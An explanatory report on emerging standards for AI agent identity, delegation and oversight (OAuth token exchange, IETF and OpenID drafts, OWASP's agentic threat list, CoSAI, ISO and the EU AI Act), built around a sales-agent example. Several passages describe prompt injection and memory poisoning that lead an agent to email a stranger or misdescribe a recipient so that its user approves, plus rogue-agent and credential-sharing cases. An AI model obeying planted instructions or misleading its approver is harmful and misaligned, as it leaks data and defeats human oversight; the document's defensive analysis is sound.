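MCP requires a server to reject tokens meant for another server, but it doesn't specify what a token should reveal about the person and the agent behind a call. Three older organisations are working on that. The IETF maintains OAuth, the OpenID Foundation builds login standards on top of it, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes standards for the web.

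### Why an agent should not borrow its user's login

The quickest way to get the sales agent working is to give it Alice's password. The database and the mail server then can't distinguish the agent from Alice, and if either one emails the customer table to a stranger, the logs show only Alice's name. Security Boulevard's *Beyond Chatbots* (2025) lists this first among eight gaps in agent security and says it makes forensic investigation "nearly impossible". This slightly overstates the problem, since timing and network addresses may still point to the agent, but an investigator would have to guess.

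The agent also inherits all of Alice's permissions. If she can approve discounts and read her team's appraisals, a planted instruction can make the agent do the same. To stop the agent, the company has to change the password, which locks Alice out too.

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization decides what that caller may do. An access token is a credential that a program presents in place of a password. It represents a limited permission and normally expires. Its scope is the list of actions it permits, such as reading the sales tables. Revocation cancels a permission before it expires.

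OAuth uses such tokens. Its working group's charter, IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol* (2026), gives the example of a photo site whose users let a printing company fetch their private pictures without giving it control of their accounts.

### From Alice's token to the agent's

A narrow token limits the damage an agent can do, but it may still identify only Alice. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693; Jones, 2020) distinguishes impersonation from delegation. If an agent impersonates Alice, no system that receives the token can tell the two apart. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token shows that it is acting for her.

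For the sales report, delegation would work like this:

1. Alice logs in to the reporting application, which receives a token for her.
2. The agent sends that token to the company's authorization server as the `subject_token`, with a token for itself as the `actor_token`. It asks for permission to read sales data at the sales database.
3. The server validates both tokens and applies the company's policy. Alice's token may contain a `may_act` field naming the agent as a party that is allowed to act for her.
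4. The server issues a new token, which the agent presents to the database.

Decoded, the new token might contain the following.

```
{"iss": "company-login",
 "sub": "alice",
 "act": {"sub": "sales-agent"},
 "aud": "sales-database",
 "scope": "sales.read",
 "iat": 1791369000,
 "exp": 1791369300}
```

The subject (`sub`) is Alice and the actor (`act`) is the agent. Only the sales database should accept the token, which expires 300 seconds after the server issues it.

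RFC 8693 doesn't guarantee a token that names both Alice and the agent. If the agent sends only Alice's token, it gets back an impersonation token, which names only Alice. If it also sends its own token, the authorization server's policy determines whether the new token names both. A vendor can therefore support token exchange and still leave the company with logs that show only Alice, so a buyer should ask to see a decoded token.

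Under the RFC, a token request that lists several scopes and targets asks for every scope at every target. If the agent requests a single token to read the sales database and write to a shared folder, it has also asked to write to the database and read the folder. Two separate requests avoid this.

Revoking Alice's token doesn't automatically revoke the agent's, though many administrators would expect it to. The exchange creates no lasting link between the two tokens. If the company closes her account one minute after the exchange, an agent with a five-minute token can keep reading sales data for another four minutes. With a one-hour token, it could continue for 59 minutes.

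### Adding a mail agent

Now suppose the sales agent hands its finished report to the mail agent that the company uses for all outgoing mail. The sales agent obtains a token for calling the mail agent, and the mail agent exchanges it for one that the mail server will accept. In the last token, the authorization server can record the chain by placing one actor inside another:

```
"sub": "alice",
"act": {"sub": "mail-agent",
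        "act": {"sub": "sales-agent"}}
```

The outermost actor is the current one, and the most deeply nested actor is the earliest. The company should also reduce the rights at each step.

| Who presents the token | Where | Actors named | What it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's application | Authorization server | None | All that Alice may do in sales and mail |
| Sales agent | Sales database | Sales agent | Reading third-quarter sales |
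| Sales agent | Mail agent | Sales agent | Asking for mail to the leadership team |
| Mail agent | Mail server | Mail agent, then sales agent | Sending one message to the leadership team |

An attacker who takes over the mail agent can't use this token to read the database. But the company's policy imposes that limit, because Jones suggests limited scopes and short lifetimes without requiring each new token to permit less than the last. According to the minutes of a July IETF meeting, George Fletcher pointed out that rights don't always narrow when a request crosses into another organisation.

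The RFC also requires the mail server to base its decision on Alice, the current actor and the token's other main contents, and to treat earlier actors in the chain as "informational only". So the server can refuse the mail agent, but it can't refuse an email on the grounds that an untrusted agent started the request. This keeps decisions simple, but it makes the chain more useful for investigating an email afterwards than for blocking it.

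### What RFC 8693 doesn't settle about long chains

The authorization server writes the nested record. The sales agent adds no signature of its own, so the mail server has no independent proof that the sales agent took part. The RFC also doesn't specify whether a server should list an agent twice if the agent makes two exchanges, or whether the server may shorten a long list.

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating the chain. It defines six profiles, some of which disclose the whole chain and others only part of it or just the current actor. Some concealment is reasonable, since a partner firm doesn't need to know the name of every program inside the company, but a partner that sees only the last agent can't check the others. In the April version on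 the IETF (2026) site, the profiles also specify when earlier actors become authoritative, which would loosen the RFC's rule that earlier actors are only informational.

Existing specifications also lack a consistent way to represent a delegated actor across different kinds of token, according to *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026). If a database and a mail server read the agent's identity from different fields, the agent can appear in one log and be missing from the other.

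A chain is also wrong from the start if agents share credentials. At the same July meeting, Karthik Rampalli described orchestrating agents that start sub-agents and let them use the orchestrator's credential, so every request seems to come from the orchestrator. Others doubted that this should be possible when a credential is tied to a secret key, and one suggested that existing OAuth features could prevent the sharing. That would work in well-built systems, but the agents that cause trouble are often badly built.

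### Adopted documents and individual drafts

Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, which then appears on the IETF's website with a number, a date and the usual formal layout. It has no official standing unless a working group adopts it. The file name usually shows whether this has happened, because adopted drafts begin with "draft-ietf" and individual ones have an author's name in place of "ietf". After adoption, the group must still agree on the text, and the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG) then decides whether to publish it.

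The distinction matters because there are so many drafts. According to IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), Fletcher told the OAuth group in June that 32 drafts on agents and delegation had arrived in six months. He had used Anthropic's model Claude to find and sort them. Seven dealt with the mechanics of delegation, and several authors were using the acronym AIP for different protocols. Fletcher also said he had agreed to review a draft that turned out to have no substance.

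The list of adopted work is much shorter. The table draws on the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts*, the July minutes, and *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026), a summary by an engineer at the login-software company Duende. WIMSE is the IETF's group on workload identity (a workload is any running program).

| Adopted document | Group | Progress in 2026 | Use for the sales agent |
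|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains | OAuth | IESG approval over the summer | Reaching a partner firm's systems on Alice's behalf |
| Transaction Tokens | OAuth | Due at the IESG in December | Carrying the details of one request between internal services |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | OAuth | In progress | Reaching outside tools through the company's single sign-on |
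| OAuth SPIFFE Client Authentication | OAuth | In progress | Proving its identity without a stored secret |
| Workload Identity Credentials | WIMSE | Final comments in July; authors hoped to finish by November | Linking the agent's name to a cryptographic key |

The first of these handles requests between companies, which a single authorization server can't. If the report needs figures from a partner firm, the agent exchanges its token at its own company's authorization server for a short-lived signed grant addressed to the partner's server. The partner's server checks the grant and issues its own access token. The partner learns who authorised the request and that Alice's company vouches for it, without having an account for Alice. The two companies must already have agreed to trust each other, and the partner relies on Alice's company to have done its checks properly.

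### A framework for agents as workloads

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) shows how to combine existing standards into what it calls an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), without inventing a new protocol. By 9 September the WIMSE group had adopted the individual draft and replaced it with its own version.

In the July text, each agent gets exactly one identifier and credentials that prove it controls that identifier. The credentials must expire and should be short-lived. The text calls fixed API keys an "antipattern" because they don't identify the agent and anyone who copies one can use it.

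The most useful rule for the sales agent is that the language model must never have access to the credentials. The software around the model attaches them to a request after the model has chosen a tool. This prevents a planted instruction from making the model reveal a key, though such an instruction could still make the model try to send a harmful email.

Kasselman and colleagues put the agent's name in the `client_id` field and the user in `sub`. Raut's individual draft, *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (2026), puts the agent in `act`, as RFC 8693 does. This is the inconsistency that McGuinness describes. At the June meeting, Fletcher said that `sub` and `act` were not capable enough to represent agents.

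Objections to AIMS in July were mostly about definitions. One participant thought the draft conflated different things, and another asked whether an agent that has only a name and a password is a workload. The question matters in practice because many agents are scripts that use a borrowed key, and someone would have to rebuild how they log in before they could use WIMSE's methods.

A routine office task, such as a daily report, may run at six in the morning, when Alice can't approve anything and her login has expired. Paul Carleton, one of MCP's core maintainers, raised this problem in July, and the group discussed whether it belonged to OAuth instead. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), also an individual draft, followed in August and adapts AIMS for platforms that host many agents for each customer. It gives each agent an identifier that the platform never reassigns, so a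 new agent can't inherit the permissions of a deleted one.

The IETF has a separate group, Web Bot Auth, for agents that visit strangers' websites, a case that NIST left out of its identity project. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) describes the group as working on cryptographic authentication for automated visitors. A shop could use this authentication to confirm which company runs a shopping agent, but not whether the customer agreed to the purchase.

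### The OpenID Foundation and AuthZEN

The OpenID Foundation's main contribution on agents so far is a white paper, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), which reviews current standards and lists problems for later work. The Paypers' *OpenID Foundation warns of security flaws in AI agent identity* highlights two of these problems. Agents can create or instruct other agents, and an agent may alternate between acting on its own and acting for a user. For example, the sales agent might tidy its own files overnight and write Alice's report in the morning. Its records would need to show whether it was acting on its own or for Alice each time.

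The paper comes from the OpenID Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence Identity Management Community Group*, which can't write the missing standards itself because protocols are out of its scope. It leaves them to the foundation's working groups or to partners such as the IETF. Its membership overlaps with the groups that do this work. Co-chair Atul Tulshibagwale of CrowdStrike co-wrote the IETF's Transaction Tokens, and co-chair Jeff Lombardo of Amazon Web Services co-wrote AIMS.

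Another of the foundation's working groups, AuthZEN, deals with what happens after a token arrives. It has defined a common way for an enforcement point to ask a decision point whether an action may proceed. The question has a subject, an action, a resource and optional context, and the answer is true or false. For the sales report, the exchange could look like this:

```
{"subject":  {"type": "user", "id": "alice"},
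 "action":   {"name": "send"},
 "resource": {"type": "report", "id": "q3-sales"},
 "context":  {"agent": "mail-agent", "to": "leadership-team"}}

{"decision": true}
```

With a shared format, the company could replace its policy engine without rewriting the gateway in front of the mail server, but the format doesn't supply the policy. The basic question has only one subject, so the company must decide where to put the agent, and two suppliers could choose differently. AARM's five decisions also can't all be expressed as true or false. The policy engine could return "false" and explain in the optional context that someone must approve the email, but the engine and the gateway would have to agree on what the explanation means.

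The foundation also works on revocation. Its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile lets one system notify another of events such as a revoked session. If the mail server subscribed to these notices, it could cut off the agent before its token expired. DeCock writes that the specification leaves implementers many choices, which a companion profile now narrows. That profile was still in public review in August.

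### Proving who publishes a tool

An agent's credentials don't protect it from a fake tool. If the sales agent finds "Company Mail" in a public directory, it needs evidence that the company published the listing.

*ARD Specification* (Bu, Guha and Smith, 2026) defines a way for agents to search for tools and other agents across many directories. ARD stands for Agentic Resource Discovery, and the August text is a proposal. Publishers describe a resource once, on their own web domain, and discovery services index the description. The specification includes provisions for binding an entry to its publisher's authority and for verification.

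A directory can check which domain an entry comes from. Normally, only someone who controls a company's domain can post an entry there, so a fake listing would have to come from another domain. But an attacker can buy a domain whose name differs by one letter, and a genuine publisher can release a carelessly built tool.

The W3C's existing standards offer another form of proof. Its decentralized identifiers let a publisher use a cryptographic key to prove it controls a name. Its verifiable credentials are signed statements that others can check, such as a statement that a particular firm produced a tool. Either method needs somebody to decide whose signatures to trust, which is as much a business decision as a technical one. The W3C's AI Agent Protocol Community Group is looking at how agents find and identify each other.

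Flanagan finds less direct duplication between the W3C and the IETF than readers might expect, but the OAuth group's June discussion suggests a good deal of duplication within the IETF.

### Consensus, votes and charters

| Body | Who takes part | How a standard gets through | What has no such standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IETF | Individuals | Rough consensus in a working group, then IESG approval | Individual drafts |
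| OpenID Foundation | Members and working-group contributors | Working-group recommendation, public review, member vote | Community-group papers |
| W3C | Member organisations and invited experts in chartered groups | Agreement in the group, then review by the members | Community-group reports |

Rough consensus means that the chairs judge whether a group has dealt with serious objections, without counting votes. When someone asked in June whether the OAuth group could sort its drafts by polling, chair Rifaat Shekh-Yusef replied that he wanted to see discussion on the mailing list and people who intended to deploy the work, and that adopted documents would come first. This is a good way to filter out drafts that nobody will use, though it favours companies that can pay engineers to write, argue and deploy.

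AIMS has authors from six companies, including OpenAI, Okta and Amazon Web Services. Kasselman also co-chairs WIMSE. His fellow chair announced the call for adoption, as is proper, but few people are involved. Fletcher worried in June that a broader charter would achieve little "if it's the same three people doing all the work".

Three days after that meeting, the IESG approved a new charter for the OAuth group that covers agents acting for users across several organisations. MCP moves faster than the IETF because its maintainers publish their priorities, and Carleton told the June meeting that proposals outside the list don't get effort. The IETF can't dismiss proposals as easily, so it is slower but also harder for one company to steer.

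At the OpenID Foundation, the profile for revocation notices had a 60-day review, with a member vote scheduled from 26 September to 10 October. A vote gives a clear result on a known date, but a majority can override an objection that an IETF chair would have to address. At the W3C, members review a working group's charter before the group starts, whereas anyone with a handful of supporters can open a community group. A vendor that advertises a "W3C agent protocol" based on a community-group report is overstating the protocol's status.

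### A valid token for the wrong email

Suppose all of this works. The mail server receives a fresh token that names Alice, the mail agent and the sales agent, and permits sending mail. The sales agent has found a stranger's address in a customer record, with an instruction to copy him in, so the email goes to him. Every signature is valid, but the token shows only that Alice authorised the agent to send mail, not that she wanted this email.

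Kasselman and colleagues call the agent's task its "mission" and say that translating a mission into permissions is out of scope. Somebody still has to turn a request such as "send the report to leadership" into a list of permissions. If a model does that, it can misread the request or follow an instruction planted by an attacker.

Several proposals try to tie a token to a particular action. OAuth already has Rich Authorization Requests, which replace a short label such as `mail.send` with structured details, such as the recipients and the attachment's name. A transaction token goes further by fixing the details of one request as it passes between a company's internal services. A thief who found one in a log couldn't use it with a different recipient. But if the agent had already chosen a stranger's address when the server issued the token, the token would fix that address as the recipient.

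*OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, 2026) addresses this by having the protected system describe the action. When the agent tries to send the email, the mail server returns a signed statement of the operation and the reason it needs approval. The agent passes the statement on unchanged, and the client presents it to the authorization server, which finds the right person to ask. If Alice agrees, the authorization server issues a token for that operation, and the mail server checks that the token matches the request before sending the email. The agent can't show Alice one recipient and use another, because altering the statement would invalidate the signature.

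This is better than a confirmation box inside the agent's own application, which the mail server cannot verify. AIMS likewise counts the user's answer in such a box as authorization only if the authorization server turns it into a grant. However, the challenge is only an individual draft, and like AARM's STEP_UP, it works only if Alice reads what she approves.

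## Shared threat lists and design guidance: OWASP and CoSAI

Alice may approve a harmful email because she trusts the agent's assurance that the recipients are correct. This danger is ninth on a list of threats to agents from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit known for its ranked lists of security risks. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an alliance of mostly technology companies, publishes design advice for agents. Both groups' documents on agents are mainly guidance, but the people who write specifications draw on them.

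### Advice and requirements

OWASP advises keeping agents to "strict tool scopes". A company could follow this by giving the sales agent only the sales database and the mail tool. But a tester couldn't fail the company for being too lax, because the advice doesn't define "strict". To turn the advice into a requirement, someone has to add a condition that a product can fail, for example that a call to any unlisted tool must have no effect.

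Specification writers still need guidance on which attacks a requirement should stop. Compiling a threat list takes many people and regular revision, so it is easier to borrow one. For example, FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a page in an AI governance framework for financial firms, links to six of OWASP's ten entries. Shared names also help an auditor trace a requirement to the threat behind it. But a threat missing from the original list may be missing from every framework that copies it.

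### How OWASP chose the ten

OWASP published the Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, after more than a year of work. OWASP (2025) credits over 100 researchers, practitioners and companies. Volunteers released a public draft, collected comments and sent the text to an expert review board with members from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, lists the Cloud Security Alliance, Airbus and JPMorgan among the organisations consulted.

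The last column below lists the cases that *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) names for each threat.

| Entry | What goes wrong | Named case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent Goal Hijack | Planted text changes what the agent is working towards | EchoLeak (Microsoft Copilot) |
| 2. Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way | Amazon Q |
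| 3. Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent acquires credentials or rights it shouldn't have | None |
| 4. Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An outside tool, model or agent is malicious or compromised | GitHub MCP exploit |
| 5. Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs harmful code | AutoGPT |
| 6. Memory and Context Poisoning | False information in the agent's memory affects later tasks | Gemini memory attack |
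| 7. Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Someone forges, alters or replays messages between agents | None |
| 8. Cascading Failures | One error spreads through connected agents | None |
| 9. Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person approves something harmful because the agent's output is convincing | None |
| 10. Rogue Agents | The agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own | Replit |

Six of the ten entries have a named case. These cases include researchers' demonstrations as well as attacks on real victims, since Sotiropoulos credits the AutoGPT case to the security firm Positive Security. Neither his slides nor the launch announcement gives a formula or vote count for the order of the entries.

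The December agentic list, which covers models that act, already has 2026 in its title, and OWASP was still offering that edition in August. The list OWASP revised in 2026 was the Top 10 for LLM Applications, which covers language models used as a component of an application.

### A false note in the agent's memory

Suppose the sales agent keeps notes from one report to the next. A customer record falsely describes an outside consultant as a new member of the leadership team, and the agent saves this in its notes. Three weeks later, the agent adds the consultant to the report's recipients. If Alice has to approve the email, the agent's message may describe him as a member of the team, and she may believe it. The attack then combines entries 6 and 9.

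AARM only requires a control system to keep context within a session, so the checkpoint may have no record of where the consultant's name came from. Sotiropoulos recommends isolating and encrypting an agent's memory and validating information before storing it. Encryption wouldn't help here, because the agent saved the false note itself, but validation would help if the company checked the name against its staff directory. The approval screen should also take the consultant's job title from the directory, so Alice doesn't have to rely on the agent's description.

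Sotiropoulos also rates the maturity of the systems that manage agents' identities. He calls a unified control plane the "ultimate destination" but a "silver bullet for now", and says today's commercial systems of record for agents are proprietary and incomplete.

### Scoring a flaw in an agent

OWASP is also developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which builds on CVSS, the usual 0-to-10 scale for the severity of software flaws. CVSS does not measure what an agent could do with the flawed software. According to Spektion, a security vendor, AIVSS combines the CVSS score with a risk score for the agent, a threat multiplier and a factor for existing defences. A flaw in a mail tool should therefore score higher if the agent can send emails without approval than if it can only draft them.

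The choice of formula matters a great deal. Lakera's *Why We Need OWASP's AIVSS* gives an earlier version:

AIVSS = ((CVSS + agent risk) / 2) × threat multiplier

If a flaw has a CVSS score of 9, the agent's risk score is 3 and the multiplier is 1, the result is 6. Putting the flawed tool inside a low-risk agent therefore makes the flaw look less serious, even if an attacker could exploit it without involving the agent. In version 0.8, OWASP bases the method on an "amplification principle", which treats an agent's features as multiplying the underlying risk.

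OWASP also cautions that calculations that treat ordinal ratings as measurements can give falsely precise results. Assessors can agree that one agent has more autonomy than another without knowing how much more.

Huang (2026) announced v0.8 in March as a joint publication with AIUC-1, in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. A company can use OWASP's mapping between AIVSS and AIUC-1 to relate a scored risk to the certificate's requirements. Another mapping is out of date because it uses the old seven-layer version of the Cloud Security Alliance's MAESTRO method.

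### Expert opinion and incident data

Critics can object that lists like these record what experts worry about more than what goes wrong. OWASP's own documents partly support this objection. The AIVSS text separately ranks ten agent risks by "expert-assessed severity". It puts tool misuse first and manipulation of the agent's goals last, but the Top 10 for Agentic Applications puts goal hijacking first. Overlapping categories explain some of the difference, since the AIVSS entry on tool misuse includes instructions hidden in a tool's description. Still, a company that could fix only one problem would choose a different one depending on which list it followed.

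OWASP's best reply is its new method for the 2026 LLM list. According to ReversingLabs, the project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Of these, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail for automated classifiers to sort. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the experts' vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one-quarter.

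Excessive agency, the risk that a model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, had fairly similar rankings in the vote and the incident data. It rose from sixth place to third. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data, and it rose only from ninth to seventh.

Prompt injection came first in the vote and in the final list, but it would have dropped out of the top ten on incident data alone. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP says that because "teams fight injection hard", fewer successful attacks reach a public database.

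This is plausible, but OWASP would need more evidence to establish it. If OWASP treats a high count as evidence of serious risk and a low count as evidence of working defences, no count could lower the ranking. OWASP could test the explanation by comparing companies with strong and weak defences, since successful injections should be much more common where defences are weak. The way incidents are classified might also explain the low count. If a planted sentence makes the sales agent leak the customer table, a database may record only the leak and not the injection that caused it.

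The published weights also don't fully explain the final order. If OWASP had averaged rank positions, a risk ranked first in the vote and eleventh in the data would score 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. A risk ranked second in both would score 2 and finish ahead of it. OWASP may instead have averaged the underlying scores, in which case a large lead in the vote could keep prompt injection first.

The objection is stronger against the agentic list, because OWASP hasn't published a comparable analysis for it. Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM list, said 2026 was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to influence the decision. Companies have used agents for less time than chatbots, so there is probably less data on them. Until OWASP does a similar analysis for agents, it is safer to use the ten entries as a checklist and ignore their order.

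### CoSAI's sponsors and committees

CoSAI is a project of OASIS Open, a consortium that develops standards and open-source software. According to CoSAI, its founding premier sponsors were Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and PayPal, and its other founding sponsors included Amazon, Anthropic, Cisco and OpenAI. Journal of Cyber Policy's *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary with New Principles* listed eleven premier sponsors in 2025, several of which sell security products. CoSAI's *Meta Joins Coalition for Secure AI as Premier Sponsor* announced another in February 2026.

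A Project Governing Board oversees the coalition, and a Technical Steering Committee sets its technical direction. Omar Santos of Cisco, who co-chairs the governing board, also sits on the board of OASIS Open, according to CoSAI's *Leadership Team*. Workstreams write many of the papers. The workstream on agents, Secure Design Patterns for Agentic Systems, began in June 2025, when the coalition had 45 partner organisations, according to CoSAI's *Coalition for Secure AI Welcomes Palo Alto Networks and Snyk* (2025). Other papers cover the AI supply chain, incident response and the training of defenders.

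### What CoSAI's papers recommend

The steering committee released its *Principles for Secure-by-Design Agentic Systems* in July 2025. Attribit ID, a website on agent governance, sums up the three principles as four questions that a company should be able to answer about any agent: who authorised it, what for, within what limits, and what it did. One principle calls for records of an agent's inputs, plans, decisions, communications and outputs. A tester could check whether the sales agent produces each kind of record. Testing whether the records are "sufficient" for an investigation would be harder, because that depends on what the investigator needs to find out.

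CoSAI's governing board approved *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* on 8 January 2026. The paper sorts nearly 40 threats into 12 categories. Its clearest recommendation, restated in CoSAI's *After RSAC 2026, the MCP Security Question Everyone Kept Asking*, is to exchange tokens at every trust boundary and never pass on a token received from an earlier caller. CoSAI connects this recommendation to a May 2025 flaw at the software company Asana that mixed data between organisations and affected up to 1,000 of them.

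MCP's authorization rules already forbid servers from passing on a client's token. This part of the advice is easy to test by sending the first server a marked token and checking whether the same token reaches the second. The company has to define its trust boundaries in advance, or it could avoid the test by treating both servers as one system. Passing the test doesn't guarantee a useful log, because the new token may still name only Alice. CoSAI approved the paper six months before MCP's July revision, so readers should check the paper's advice against the newer rules.

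CoSAI's steering committee approved *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) on 20 March. The paper addresses the problems that arise when companies manage agents with identity systems designed for people. CoSAI's *Who's Minding the Agent* gives two examples. In one, an agent makes unauthorised changes using a person's login, and the changes are logged under that person's name. In the other, an agent combines several data sources and reveals information that no single source contained.

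A tester can check whether the log names the agent by having the agent perform a harmless action and then reading the log. It is harder to test whether an agent might draw sensitive conclusions from permitted data, because nobody can list all of those conclusions in advance. NIST posed the same problem as an open question in February.

*The Future of Agentic Security*, a companion paper released in May, discusses future autonomous swarms of agents. These are so different from most companies' current systems that the paper offers testers little practical help.

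### The Alliance's seat at CoSAI

When the Cloud Security Alliance launched the CSAI Foundation on 23 March, it announced a collaboration with CoSAI that included a seat on the Technical Steering Committee. The seat lets the Alliance contribute to the workstreams and align its own programme with theirs. Santos called the collaboration a step towards a "unified approach". The committee had approved the identity paper three days before the announcement, so that paper is not evidence of the Alliance's influence. The two organisations don't seem to have published a joint paper since.

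OWASP received a similar invitation a year earlier. In *CosAI welcomes OWASP!*, van der Veer (2025) told OWASP's board that OWASP would be the committee's first non-sponsor member.

Anyone can contribute to OWASP's lists, so contributors include people who have seen attacks in many kinds of company. OWASP (2026) reports over 30,000 members in its generative AI project, but this figure counts members on LinkedIn, and far fewer write or review documents. CoSAI has a narrower base, but its sponsors employ engineers who build the affected systems and can change them. The two groups differ less in funding, because OWASP's project also has sponsors. It announced four in September, two of which, F5 and WitnessAI, are at its gold level.

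The organisations also share people. Matt Saner of Amazon Web Services is an elected member of CoSAI's board and sat on the review board for OWASP's agentic list. Chris Hughes, who co-chairs the AARM working group, also sat on that review board. This overlap makes it easier to keep the documents consistent, but it means that agreement between them is not independent confirmation that they identify the right threats.

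OWASP is now moving towards specifications. In September it announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation, to extend its guidance to "practical runtime enforcement". AARM already covers that subject under the Cloud Security Alliance. If the two texts use different terms for the same decision, vendors will have to choose between them or support both. CoSAI has invited OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance to join its steering committee, which would be a sensible place to prevent such a mismatch.

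## Formal standards and the law: ISO, the European bodies and audit rules

CoSAI can help two committees agree on their terms, but it can't oblige a company to follow the result, as a law can. Lawmakers often rely on formal standards bodies for technical detail.

### How a standard gets through ISO

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through SC 42, the AI subcommittee of their joint information technology committee, JTC 1. According to ISO, the US standards institute ANSI runs SC 42's secretariat. Each national member has one vote. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) listed 25 voting members for its May plenary, including China, Russia and the United States, so a rule about agents would need support from countries with rival AI industries.

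| Stage | What happens | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A member proposes a new standard | Two-thirds of votes in favour, and enough members offer experts |
| Preparation | Experts write a working draft | The working group agrees on a text |
| Committee | Members comment on the draft (optional) | Consensus in the committee |
| Enquiry | National bodies study the full draft for 12 weeks | A vote, with comments |
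| Approval | National bodies get the final text for eight weeks | A yes-or-no vote, skipped if the enquiry led to no technical changes |
| Publication | ISO and IEC publish the standard | Regular reviews follow |

At the enquiry and approval stages, a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If all 25 members vote and nobody else does, 17 votes in favour would meet the first condition, but the draft needs 19 because seven votes against would defeat it.

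The process usually takes 18 months to three years. ISO's April list of new proposals puts several on a 36-month track (ISO, 2026). Projects can also run late. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) supported a nine-month extension for a classification of AI methods in its October 2024 resolutions, which moved publication to April 2027. The United Kingdom objected, but one member can't block such a decision.

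### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that STAR for AI uses at Level 2, dates from 2023. It requires an organisation to write an AI policy, make people responsible for it, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, and choose controls. The organisation must also audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct what has failed. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify leaving any of them out.

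One of these controls calls for event logs, at least while a system is in use. It doesn't specify what each entry should contain, and no control requires a check on the sales agent's email before it goes out. Two certified companies could therefore keep very different logs, and only one of them might be able to block an email.

ISO wrote the standard for any organisation that makes or uses AI. A detailed rule about tool calls would be irrelevant to a hospital that uses AI only to read scans, so the standard has each organisation choose its safeguards based on its own risk assessment. An auditor can object if a company breaks its own rule about outside email, but has much less basis for objecting that the rule is weak.

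SC 42 doesn't seem to have published a standard specifically for agents, but two of its projects could help. ISO/IEC 24970, which was already under way in October 2024, covers event logging in AI systems and includes a common information model. This could make records from different vendors easier to compare, although a general model for AI systems may not have a field for a denied email or its approver. The other project, ISO/IEC 42119-8, covers benchmarking and attack testing for generative AI. InDiplomacy (2026) reports that Singapore announced it in April, when it was still a proposal. Such tests could measure how often a model follows a planted instruction, but not whether a gateway stops the resulting email.

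### From a request in Brussels to a presumption of conformity

European standards can have a direct legal effect. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, and the European Commission asks standards bodies to write detailed standards for meeting them. The Commission's *General FAQ* says these harmonised standards translate legal requirements into technical specifications.

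In May 2023, the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards on ten subjects, including record keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity, according to The European Files. Their joint committee, JTC 21, writes the drafts, and national members comment and vote on them. The Commission can then cite a finished standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

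Under Article 40 of the Act, regulators must presume that a high-risk system that follows a cited standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. They can rebut this presumption with evidence. A company can instead comply in its own way, but then it has to show that its approach meets those requirements. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't create this presumption.

An agent that only totals sales by region probably isn't high-risk, but one that ranks individual salespeople so that managers can evaluate them probably is, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance. Most duties fall on the provider, which can be a company that builds such an agent and puts it into service under its own name. A company that buys the agent has fewer duties, including assigning competent people to oversee it.

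### Would approval before each email satisfy Article 14?

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Suppose the agent prepares the ranking, and an AARM system uses STEP_UP to hold the email for Alice's approval.

| What Article 14 wants the overseer to be able to do | What the approval request contributes |
|---|---|
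| Understand the system's abilities and limits | Very little without training and instructions |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Nothing, and frequent requests may make this worse |
| Interpret the output correctly | Some help, if it shows the data behind the ranking |
| Reject, override or reverse the output | A chance to reject the email before it goes |
| Stop the system | Nothing, because it holds one action while the agent keeps working |

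Approval before execution would therefore meet only part of Article 14. It also might not be necessary for every action, because the Act requires oversight in proportion to the system's risk, autonomy and context. The company could let the agent read sales figures without approval and have Alice approve only the ranking.

Alice also has to review the part of the agent's work that could cause harm. If the request shows her only the recipients and a subject line, she can catch a stranger's address, but the harm may be in the ranking itself. She could approve a correctly addressed email without noticing that the agent has marked down a salesperson for three months of parental leave.

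A harmonised standard could specify what the reviewer must see and how much time she should have. JTC 21 is working on one, prEN 18229-3, which Luxembourg's Portail Qualité still lists as under development.

### Late drafts and postponed duties

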